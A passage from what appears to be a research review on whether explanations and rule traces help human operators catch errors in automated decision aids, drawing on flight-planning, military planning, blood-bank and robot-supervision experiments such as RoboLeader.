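The explanation lowered situation awareness in the quarter of participants who claimed the most familiarity. During the second game, Schaffer and colleagues hid the display and asked participants to estimate how often the other diners had responded in kind. In this quarter, those who had seen the bar chart gave less accurate estimates. Schaffer and colleagues call this automation bias and also suggest information overload as an explanation. Information overload fits better, because these participants did not follow the advice any more often.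 Reading the chart may have taken attention away from the game. An overseer who uses a trace in place of the radar display could have the same problem.

Professional expertise may work differently. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues studied novices and experts, and criticised earlier research for relying on simulated systems that gave explanations only after making a recommendation. According to Schaffer and colleagues' summary, novices were much more likely to follow recommendations because they lacked knowledge of the field, while experts first wanted a strong argument based on that knowledge.

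This makes experts harder to persuade, but it does not show that they catch more errors. An expert who demands a good argument may accept wrong advice when the argument is good, as with the unpaid invoices. To find out, a researcher would have to give both groups right and wrong advice and measure how well each group tells them apart (d′) separately from how readily it accepts advice. If experts only had a stricter cut-off, they would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

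### Showing the whole rule base, or less of it

A person who sees one rule at a time may not realise what the rest of the program could have done. *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems* (Nakatsu and Benbasat, 2003) tested two remedies. One was deep explanations, which describe the principles of the field behind a recommendation, much like the justifications in earlier sections. The other was a diagram that arranged the rules in a hierarchy, so that users could see how the system got from facts to a recommendation. Participants used either the hierarchy or a flat display of the same information, with or without deep explanations.

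Nakatsu and Benbasat measured how well and how quickly people completed a series of tasks, and used computer logs to reconstruct how they solved the problems. Performance improved on certain tasks, and people were more likely to choose the right strategy when they had support that suited the task. These results are better evidence of understanding than questionnaire answers, because participants had to use what they had seen. A hierarchy might also help an overseer notice a gap. In the air-defence example, a diagram of all the rules for classifying aircraft would have no branch for position. But people who can find their way around a rule base may still miss what it lacks, and problem-solving scores don't measure how many wrong recommendations people would reject.

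The opposite approach is to show less of the reasoning. In *Do Novice and Expert Users of Clinical Decision Support Tools Need Different Explanations?*, Mombini, Tulu and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment on long and short rule traces for treating chronic wounds. A long trace would give detailed if-then rules, for instance that if a wound on the sole of the foot contains no dead tissue and is not very small, it needs pressure relief. A short trace would mention only the main conditions, such as that a clinician had recently cleaned the wound and relieved the pressure. They predicted that nurses with little experience of wounds would prefer the long trace and specialists the short one.

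The length of an explanation could affect reliance as well as preference. Van der Waa and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which explanations with too many factors led people to rely too heavily on the system, while those with too few led them to rely on themselves. Mombini and colleagues cite *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) for the same two risks in clinical systems.

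The wound-care experiment, as planned, would provide little evidence about oversight. It would measure trust, acceptance, use of explanations and treatment decisions, but the plan mentions no deliberately wrong advice. At least 30 clinicians would each be assigned to one of three kinds of explanation. With two levels of experience, each combination could have only about five people.

The recommendation also comes from a machine-learning model that analyzes a photograph of the wound, while the developers take the if-then rules from written care guidelines. The rules would look like a trace to a nurse, but they don't record how the model reached its answer. They could still be useful as a second opinion, since a conflict between a rule and the recommendation would be a reason to look again. But if the model misread the photograph and its advice happened to agree with a rule, the rule would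 make a bad recommendation look justified.

### Meta-analyses of explained advice

Single experiments with 20 or 45 people give uncertain results, so a meta-analysis combines many experiments to get a more precise average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. "XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence. Effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average person with explanations did half a standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group.

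| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, as the share of best moves did in the restaurant game, an effect of 0.52 means about six more correct decisions in 100, and an effect of 0.09 means about one more. The smaller effect is doubtful because it was largest (0.28) in the four studies with the highest risk of bias. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found that adding explanations had a small effect, which was not statistically significant.

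Haag searched for studies of machine learning and explainable AI, so the results do not cover classic rule-based advisers such as the one the auditors used. In the nearest match, a pair of experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues (2021), participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with help from a machine-learning model. The explanations were if-then rules that a separate method had derived from the model's behaviour, not rules the model had applied.

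According to Haag, the model's predictions improved accuracy in these experiments, but the rules added no significant gain. Participants already tended to follow the predictions more when they were right than when they were wrong, and the rules did not change this. This result is the closest in the meta-analysis to a test of whether rules help people tell right advice from wrong, and it gives no sign that they do. Alufaisan and colleagues suspected that information overload kept the rules from helping.

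The pooled figures cannot show whether explanations help operators catch errors, because a small gain in total accuracy can hide a fall in the number of errors caught. Citations can also overstate the evidence for explanations. Haag's introduction lists a study by van der Waa and colleagues among those in which explanations improved performance, although the improvement they found was not significant and they concluded that neither kind of explanation helped.

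Some of the individual studies Haag summarizes did look at errors, and their results conflict. Carton and colleagues asked people to judge whether online comments were toxic, and found that explanations led them to miss more of the toxic ones. Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether meals contained more than a certain amount of fat, and illustrated the system's advice with pictures of other meals. These examples made people better at detecting the system's mistakes. One possible reason is that anyone can compare photographs of food, so the explanation gave people evidence they could judge for themselves. The participants in the insulin study had no such way to check a threshold of 31 degrees.

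*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured both accuracy and how often people recovered from the system's errors. In its visual reasoning task, most of the gain in accuracy again came from showing people the system's prediction, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of information added to it. People recovered from the system's errors most often when they saw the probability the system assigned to each answer.

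## Experiments on when advice arrives and who works first

Participants in the insulin experiment saw the system's advice together with the facts of the case. They might have caught more of its errors if they had chosen a dose themselves before seeing the advice. Researchers in aviation, military planning and blood banking have tested versions of this idea by varying how much of the work the computer did and when.

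### Brittleness

A brittle system fails in cases its designers did not foresee. Every rule base or planning model simplifies the world, and its designers can't list everything they left out. The convoy adviser from the first section judges the ford by rainfall alone. If a dam upstream releases water on a dry day, no rule closes the ford, and the adviser's output looks the same as on any other dry day.

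Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe the usual "safety valve" of keeping a person in the loop to make the final decision. Their experiments tested how well this works when the computer has already suggested an answer.

### Three versions of a flight-planning tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a tool for changing an aircraft's route during a flight. A map showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and the computer calculated the time and fuel for any route. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each version of the tool:

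- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had all of these functions, and the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case.

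The pilots thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases. The tool did not show a rule trace, but the experimenters told pilots with the automatic version that its suggestion was based on no turbulence and no precipitation, and that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own. This short explanation was faithful but left out that the program treated the forecast as certain, and so counted a route that just missed a predicted storm as clear of it.

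That omission mattered in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. Some of the storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With its strictest limits, the computer suggested an eastern route between two large, severe storms, which could have merged because summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer suggested a western route, which the researchers considered much better. They had chosen this case because the automatic suggestion was poor.

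| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: explored more than one direction in detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: explored more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route (the last row). That is true of these 20 pilots, but one in ten pilots accepting it with one design and four in ten with the other is weak evidence about pilots in general. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

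### What the pilots said as they worked

The first case gives firmer evidence that the suggestion changed how pilots thought. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms, but those who sketched usually stayed farther from the storms. Routes differed significantly between the versions (p < 0.004), and the pilots' spoken reasoning suggests why.

Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route. At one navigation point, they could either turn towards the destination, close to the storm's forecast position, or stay farther north for longer. To decide, they zoomed in on the map, saw how near the shorter leg came to the storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. One pilot asked how much farther north the route could go. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and concluded it was fine, often without displaying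 the individual legs.

All the routes in this case were reasonable, so nobody made an error, but the same habit of mind could be dangerous in another case. Layton and colleagues had predicted that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertainty, but they admit they had not foreseen that this would happen in the first case.

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out an alternative in another direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not simply accepting whatever the computer offered. Several of them then rejected the western route because they found moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third, and went back to the computer's eastern route. They examined that route less strictly than their own and didn't ask what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew.

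One of these pilots compared the time and fuel for the suggested route before he looked at the weather. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The four pilots did over-rely in this report's sense, since they accepted a wrong recommendation, but that doesn't explain why they accepted it. Warning them to check the computer's work would have helped little, because they were already checking it and needed instead to apply the same test to both routes.

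The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a report on the dispatchers, describes the procedure as identical. From the results of both groups, Smith and colleagues conclude that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. If so, a later explanation cannot undo all of the effect, because the operator will read it with a view of the weather that the suggestion helped to form.

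### Advice against no advice

The flight-planning experiment compared pilots who received a suggested route with pilots who sketched their own and never received a suggestion. It can't show whether operators should work first and see the computer's answer afterwards, because no one who had sketched a western route was then shown the eastern one to see if they would keep their own.

The on-request version is closer to a test, because those pilots could study the weather before asking for a route. Three of the ten chose the eastern route, almost as many as with the automatic version. One pilot who didn't choose it had looked only briefly at the weather before asking for a suggestion. He then sketched two western routes of his own and spent a long time comparing them with the storms' movement. So the work a person does after seeing advice can also matter.

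Sketching did not guarantee a good route either. Working without help from the computer, one pilot went from point to point, each time choosing the leg that looked farthest from the nearest storm, and ended up on the poor eastern route. He had never compared the eastern and western directions overall, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly better.

Working without suggestions also had drawbacks in the ordinary cases. In the second case, a northern route had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten who sketched had not looked at the winds on the map. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north. In the third case, one pilot who sketched went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Two others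 each made six attempts before settling on a route.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when automatic suggestions are worth having. Suppose that the suggestion is poor in a share q of cases and that accepting a poor one does as much harm as H minutes of delay. In those cases, suggestions raise the chance of a poor choice by 0.3 (from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10). In ordinary cases, suppose they save 8 minutes for the 4 pilots in 10 who would otherwise go the wrong way, or 3.2 minutes on average. The suggestions do more harm than good if

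0.3 × q × H > 3.2 × (1 − q).

If one suggestion in 100 is poor, H must exceed about 1,060 minutes (nearly 18 hours) of delay. An airline might well consider flying between two severe thunderstorms worse than that. The estimate leaves out fuel and treats every ordinary case like the second one, and the true figures could be quite different because each group had only ten pilots. But it shows that the answer depends mainly on how often the system is brittle and how bad its failures are. Both are hard for designers to estimate, since brittle cases are the ones they didn't anticipate.

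### Military planners who worked first

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, tested more directly whether working first helps. Weasel is a planning program that lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. A user enters assumptions about the enemy's mission, units and habits, and the program generates every arrangement consistent with those assumptions and a set of fixed rules. One rule is that the leading unit on any approach must be there to defend or delay.

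Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force each worked on three scenarios using three methods. In one method, they wrote their own list of enemy arrangements, saw Weasel's list, and chose one of the two. In another, they wrote their own list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing their own. Two evaluators scored the lists from 1 to 10.

For one scenario, Weasel's list omitted arrangements in which the enemy covered every approach. Hayes and colleagues had given participants a page setting out Weasel's fixed rules so that they could understand the program's behaviour, but some still repeated the omission. The article gives their number as three of 18 in one place and five in another. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand.

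Four of the five had written their own list first. Hayes and colleagues conclude that they did not find the benefit of working first that they had expected from the flight-planning research. But people worked first in two of the three methods, so if order made no difference, about three or four of the five would have worked first anyway. The result therefore doesn't suggest that working first made things worse, and five people are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

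The choice-only method may have hidden such a benefit. A planner who mostly preferred Weasel's list had to accept it unchanged, even if they had noticed the missing arrangement. With the ability to edit the list, they could have added the arrangement. An operator who works first therefore also needs a way to combine their own answer with the aid's.

Three of the five participants who repeated the omission were experts, defined by Hayes and colleagues as people with at least six years' military experience. The study had only five experts, so three of five experts repeated the omission, compared with two of the 13 less experienced participants. If the five who repeated it had been drawn at random from all 18 participants, three or more would be experts about 10% of the time. This is only a hint that experts are more vulnerable, but it gives no support to the idea that expertise protects people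 from a system's omissions. Unaided, the experts had produced significantly better lists than the others (p = 0.001).

Overall, Weasel improved the lists (p = 0.018). The gain was clear for less experienced planners (p = 0.0002), but the experts' scores did not change significantly. Even in the brittle scenario, the average score was slightly higher with Weasel than without it, though not significantly (p = 0.51). Average quality alone would not show that some people copied Weasel's mistake.

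Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route. The planner still has some useful options, while a pilot on the wrong route has a storm ahead. But someone looking at the eastern route can see the storms beside it, whereas nothing on Weasel's list shows that an arrangement is missing. The omission is hard to notice for the same reason that a rule nobody wrote is hard to notice.

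### Computers that check the person's work

A critiquing system lets the person solve the problem and comments on errors it detects. According to DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, the system takes in the problem and the person's partial or final solution. Such a system can work with limited knowledge, so it suits fields that nobody could fully describe in rules.

For example, a critic for the convoy might contain only the load ratings of bridges. It couldn't plan a route without data on fords, fuel and checkpoints, but it could still warn a commander who had planned to take a 30-tonne truck over a 20-tonne bridge. Having planned the whole route, the commander could compare the warning with their own view of it.

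In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) compared this approach with automation in a hospital laboratory task. Before a transfusion, medical technologists may have to identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack the donated red cells. They mix the patient's serum with test cells and use the pattern of reactions to rule some antibodies in and others out. Wrongly ruling out an antibody early can cause errors in the rest of the analysis.

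The pilot study had 32 certified technologists. One version of the computer completed subtasks when the technologist asked it to, while the other monitored the technologist's own analysis and critiqued it. Technologists made 29% more errors with automatic completion than with critiquing. This is a relative increase, for example from 14 errors to about 18.

Both versions provided computer support, so this is a better comparison than the one between pilots with and without suggestions. But critiquing differed from the other version in two ways, because the technologist did the work first and the computer also checked it. The lower number of errors could be due to closer attention, the checking, or both.

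In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. The group with the critiquing system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across four cases, with no misdiagnoses in three of them and some in the fourth.

How much that fourth case counts against critiquing depends on whether AIDA had the knowledge to solve it. If it did, some technologists must have ignored or misunderstood a correct critique, or received none at the step where they went wrong. If it did not, the remaining errors come from the program's brittleness and should be compared with those of unaided technologists on the same case. Fewer errors with AIDA would mean that partial checking still helped, while more would mean that people had taken the lack of a critique as approval.

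The main hazard of a critic is its silence, which looks the same whether the program has checked a step or cannot check it. In an invented example, an unaided technologist makes 10 errors in 100 cases. With a critic, they become less careful and make 15, but they correct every error it detects. If the critic detects 80% of the errors, 3 remain. If it detects only 20%, as might happen in an unusual set of cases, 12 remain, which is more than without the critic. With these numbers, the critic helps only if it detects more than a third of the errors.

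AIDA's results also show that the program helped people catch their own mistakes, whereas the error in the eastern route was the program's. Testing whether people can catch the program's mistakes would require giving technologists wrong critiques of correct work and counting how many changed a right answer because of them. Someone who works first can still give up a right answer. The commander in the bridge example had correctly preferred the bridge but abandoned it after a faithful explanation based on an outdated load rating.

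### Making people think before they rely on advice

Designers can also keep the computer's recommendation and add a step that makes the operator think about the case, a method called cognitive forcing. The operator may have to record a decision before seeing the advice, wait before accepting it, or complete a partial explanation. These steps take effort in every case, including the many in which the advice is right.

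The main drawback of having people decide first is that they may hold on to a wrong answer. Suppose an operator's first answers conflict with 20 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Berger and colleagues found that people in such conflicts rejected 80% of wrong advice and adopted 34% of right advice. At those rates, the operator would catch 8 errors and reject about 13 right recommendations. This does less harm than accepting all 30 only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.65 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The rates don't show what the same people would have done if the advice had come first, so we can't tell how much of the resistance came from deciding first.

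The time added by a compulsory wait is easier to predict. If an operator must wait 30 seconds before accepting each of 100 recommendations, the waits add 50 minutes. If the operator catches five more errors as a result, that is ten minutes of waiting per error. But a wait doesn't draw attention to the weak point in the advice. The pilots who sketched noticed how close the storm was because they had to choose a leg next to it. Pilots who spent an extra 30 seconds looking at the national map might only have become more comfortable with the computer's route.

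A partial explanation can direct an operator's attention. In the air-defence example, the display could show the conditions about the identification signal and the speed, then prompt the operator to check another radar and enter whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. If the system had attached the wrong altitude to the track, the operator's answer would conflict with the system's conclusion.

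The operator can also misread the other radar. Suppose that 80 of 100 hostile classifications are right, that a wrong altitude causes 5 of the 20 errors, and that operators misread the direction of flight 5% of the time. They would catch nearly all of those 5 errors but wrongly question 4 of the 80 correct classifications. They would miss most of the other 15 errors, because the line left blank doesn't check the inputs that caused them. A designer who leaves only one line blank therefore has to guess which input is likely to fail.

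The restaurant game experiment gives some support for this kind of design. Only the players who had to enter their own estimates before seeing the adviser's followed it less when it contained errors.

Layton and colleagues propose other ways to divide the work. The computer could dim every route segment where turbulence exceeds a chosen level and let the pilot connect the rest. It could also show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them. The third case gives a reason to doubt the second idea, because nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions had already explored more than one direction. At least three of the four who chose the eastern route therefore had an alternative to compare it with. Layton and colleagues add that people may fixate on the options the computer shows and miss a better one.

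Their remaining proposal is an alert when a route comes too close to a developing storm, or a planner that withholds such routes altogether. This could have prevented the eastern suggestion, but it addresses only the weakness that the designers now know about.

### Practice at finding faults

Training can shift some of the effort to before operators have a decision to make. Hayes and colleagues recommend teaching users to regard planning systems as fallible sources of suggestions, but they leave open how well this would work. General warnings may not be enough, since participants in the second insulin experiment overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing its errors in practice.

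Debugging would give trainees a more specific task. An instructor could show pilots the eastern route with its stated limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, tell them it was a poor suggestion, and ask them to find out why. It was poor because the program treats forecasts as certain. That fact would help them with every later storm, and no single explanation of a route would reveal it. Clancey proposed an exercise with the same advantage, in which students would look for cases that MYCIN got wrong.

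Such training would take instructors' time and require a collection of known failures. Teaching the pilots to use the tool took half of the three-hour flight-planning session, so lessons about its faults would have made the session longer or left less time to practice its ordinary functions. Trainees who had seen a long series of failures might also become suspicious of all the tool's advice. They would then catch more errors only by rejecting more good advice, so a test after the training should include both good and bad advice and report d′ and c separately.

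### When there is no time to work first

Operators in fast-paced work may object that they have no time to solve a problem before looking at the computer's answer. This is a reasonable objection to working out every case in full. Layton and colleagues note that searching for a good route could use up time and attention when time is critical, and the two pilots who each made six attempts before settling on a route had no deadline. The graders whom Faas and colleagues studied had 20 minutes for 82 answers. If fully marking one answer took a minute, they would have needed more than four times as long.

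But time alone did not protect the pilots. They had about 90 minutes for four cases, or more than 20 minutes each on average, and four of the ten with automatic suggestions still chose the eastern route. They had enough time to work out an alternative and did so, but they didn't consider how the storms beside the suggested route might grow, which takes far less time than planning a route from scratch.

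An operator can therefore work first on just part of the problem. A grader could spend ten minutes marking ten borderline answers independently, which would leave about eight seconds for each of the other 72. The grader would catch fewer errors among those 72, so this helps only if the borderline answers contain a large enough share of the mistakes. A pilot could spend half a minute deciding how far to stay from any severe storm and then apply that distance to every route, including the computer's.

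Operators can also do some of the work before the fast phase begins. Military planners list possible enemy arrangements before a battle and revise the lists as reports arrive. On the evening before a trip, a convoy commander could decide which crossings are acceptable and what water level would close each one. When a recommendation arrives the next day, the commander needs only to compare it with those limits and check the current readings.

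This kind of preparation fails when the situation changes in a way the commander did not foresee, and the system may be brittle in that same situation. A critic running alongside the operator could still check the parts it covers without making anyone wait. When only seconds remain and the operator has neither prepared limits nor an independent view of the situation, asking the operator to decide first will mostly delay the decision. The people who set up the system have to choose in advance what it may do in such cases without a real check.

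## Simulations of command and supervisory control

The pilots and military planners in the previous section worked on one problem at a time, but a commander in the field usually has several, such as following radio messages, watching a camera feed and judging a program's recommendation to change route. Researchers simulate this kind of work to learn how much of a program's reasoning an operator can use while doing other tasks. Many of these simulations come from the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners. The experimenters usually scripted the reasons shown to operators or took them from another kind of program, and seldom used a rule engine, which limits what the results can show about rule traces.

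### A plan, its reasons and a forecast

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model that sorts the information a display can show about an agent into three levels. They use "agent" to mean software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

1. Level 1 is the plan: the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints the agent took into account.
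3. Level 3 is the forecast: the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

For the convoy adviser, level 1 would be the recommendation to take the northern road. Level 2 would add that the ford is impassable and the bridge too weak. Level 3 might add that the convoy will arrive in five hours, with a one-in-ten chance that mud blocks the road. Level 2 is the closest to a rule trace, though it can also include trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 has almost no counterpart in a trace. MYCIN's certainty factors expressed belief in a conclusion about the patient, not a prediction of what would happen if the physician followed the advice.

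The three levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and predicting, the three parts of situation awareness. Each part of situation awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues say their levels need not. An operator who is short of time may need only the plan and the forecast, and would then go without the middle level, which is the one that resembles a trace.

Chen and colleagues also classify the possible outcomes when an operator responds to advice. They list the four from the first section and a fifth, in which the agent is wrong and the operator overrides it but makes the wrong correction. An example is the commander who rightly rejects the northern road but then picks the wrong crossing. They also caution against expecting trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who sees more of an unreliable agent ought to trust it less.

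### Two plans for every mission

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Participants had to weigh factors such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities against what the commander wanted. Each participant used all three versions of the display.

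The first version showed the basic plans. The second added reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor. The third added uncertainty, by making wedges and vehicle icons see-through and including lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The experimenters appear to have prepared the reasons for each mission themselves, so the experiment tested how reasons were presented rather than the output of a rule engine.

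*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, reports that participants accepted 87% of correct recommendations when they saw the reasons and 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. Showing the reasons had raised acceptance by 11 points, so the rate with the plan alone was about 76%. Neither workload nor response time appeared to change with the level of transparency.

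Judging oversight also requires the matching figures for bad plans. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's work with the model, states that performance in this experiment rose with the level of transparency. Correct acceptance barely changed between the second and third versions, so any further rise in performance must have come mainly from operators rejecting bad plans, where a statement of uncertainty ought to help.

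The two-plan format also makes it easier than usual to reject the first plan. An operator who doubted it could choose the finished alternative beside it, and if the second plan was the right one, that choice could not lead to the fifth outcome in Chen's table. A commander whose adviser gives only one route has to find another without help.

Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up for IMPACT, a military project on planning for several unmanned vehicles at once. One display gave only the reasons, a second added a forecast, and a third also added uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, the rate of correct acceptance was lowest with reasons alone and highest with all three, but Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. Participants rated the display as less usable when it included uncertainty.

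Some of the uncertainty statements in the follow-up also included the agent's assumptions, which an operator can question. In one, the length of a search was unknown and the agent assumed that the missing man would be found quickly. The pilots who chose the eastern route had no such statement to warn them that the program treated the forecast as certain. Here too the reasons appear to have been prepared text, and a real planner could display such a statement only if its designers knew they had made the assumption.

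### RoboLeader and the age of a report

The clearest evidence on wrong advice comes from RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person manage a team of robots. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had each participant supervise a convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, as it drove through a simulated city. RoboLeader suggested route changes, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also watched the cameras for threats, read messages from command and answered questions about the situation. A message of some kind arrived about every 30 seconds.

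Each participant received 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, six of them wrong. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, such as fog or heavy traffic, on the convoy's planned route. Command sent messages reporting whether a hazard was real or had cleared. If the fog had lifted, the original route was safe and the participant should have rejected the suggested change. The experimenters decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong and what the messages would contain, so no rule engine generated the reasons. The messages were still much like lines of a trace in form, because each gave the fact that had triggered the recommendation.

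One group of 20 people read only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also read the reason, for example "Activity in area: Dense Fog". A third group read the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
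| People who accepted no wrong suggestion, of 20 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the reason (p = 0.001), and wrongful rejections did not rise significantly. The group averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 without the reason and 2.2 with it, while c moves from −0.8 to −0.2. Because they come from group averages, these values only approximate how well individuals told right suggestions from wrong ones. But in this experiment, a short reason made operators better at telling them apart, whereas the invented trace in the first section only made operators more willing to accept suggestions.

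The reason probably helped because participants could use it to decide what to check. A participant who read "Dense Fog" could look for a message from command about fog. Command's messages were reliable and appeared in the same display. If they had been based on the same old weather report that RoboLeader used, participants who checked them would have found the same mistake.

Much of this did not show in the total score. Out of 18 decisions, people got an average of 14.1 right without the reason and 15.7 right with it, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.053). Two-thirds of the suggestions were correct and nearly everyone accepted most of those, so the groups had less room to differ in their totals.

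Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. People in the third group accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those in the second (p = 0.016), and d′ fell to about 1.7. Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would have this effect. They attribute it to ambiguity, because participants could not easily tell what a report's age meant for their decision. An hour-old report of fog might look recent enough to act on, even though command had since said the fog had lifted.

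This complicates the earlier idea of showing a date beside the bridge's load rating. The date might still help with the bridge, because bridges change slowly and the commander can call the engineers. But a fog report's age in hours is hard to interpret without knowing how long fog usually lasts. A display could instead mark a report as superseded when a newer one about the same hazard arrives. The operator would then not have to compare the two reports, but somebody would have to program the display to match them correctly.

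The groups that caught more errors trusted RoboLeader less. The group that read only the reason trusted it least, significantly less than the group that also read the report's age (p = 0.029). Wright and colleagues had expected the reason to increase trust. Since a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, the lower trust better matched its reliability, as Chen and colleagues' model implies. A developer choosing the display by its trust score would have picked the third version.

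Decision times are harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, which they use to mean going along with the agent without enough thought. People in the second group who accepted a wrong suggestion took 6.1 seconds on average to do so, compared with 8.0 for those in the first (p = 0.032). But the second group also accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, and only 11 of its members accepted any. Across all decisions, the three groups took about the same time.

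In a second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on RoboLeader's suggested route. Access to the reason for the suggestion now had little effect on complacency. Adding the report's age again appeared to increase complacency, as operators performed worse and decided faster, and individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. People who could compare the hazards on both routes may no longer have needed RoboLeader's message to know where to look. If so, a trace helps most when the rest of the display gives the operator little information, and designers may do better to improve the map than the explanation.

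### Knowing the situation and catching the error

Wright and colleagues measured situation awareness separately, with 18 questions on each of three topics: the people and objects around the convoy, the reasons for the participant's own choices, and what would happen to the convoy next. Higher scores indicate better awareness.

| Average score | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
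| Perceiving | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Understanding | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| Predicting | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

The third group scored highest on perceiving and predicting, and its lead over the second group on perceiving was significant (p = 0.019). Yet it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the second group. Measuring only the perceiving and predicting parts of situation awareness would have led researchers to recommend the display that showed the report's age.

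An operator may know where the convoy is, which threats are nearby and what lies ahead, and still accept a wrong suggestion because they missed the message that the fog had cleared. To reject a suggestion, the operator needs to know the fact that makes it wrong, and a general test of awareness may not ask about that fact. Scores for understanding matched the pattern of errors caught more closely, with the second group highest, but those differences were not significant.

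*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the results of such tests depend on the questions asked. Forty-five college students watched a display of a small ground robot travelling with soldiers. The first group saw the state of the robot's battery and other resources. The second also saw map zones that could help or harm the robot, such as areas of rough ground or possible shelling. The third saw all of this, along with uncertainty and a forecast. The robot followed a predefined path in prepared scenarios, so the zones stood in for its reasoning and no rule engine produced them.

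Three of the eight questions concerned the hazard zones, which the first group could not see. The first group correctly answered why the robot's resources had fallen 31% of the time, and the second group did so 86% of the time. Boyce and colleagues left these three questions out of the comparison of all three groups because they considered them unfair to the first group. They dropped another question for statistical reasons. A combined test on the remaining four was significant (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons found no significant differences between groups. The groups' average scores ranged from 76% to 78%. A separate comparison of the second and third groups also found no significant difference (p = 0.978).

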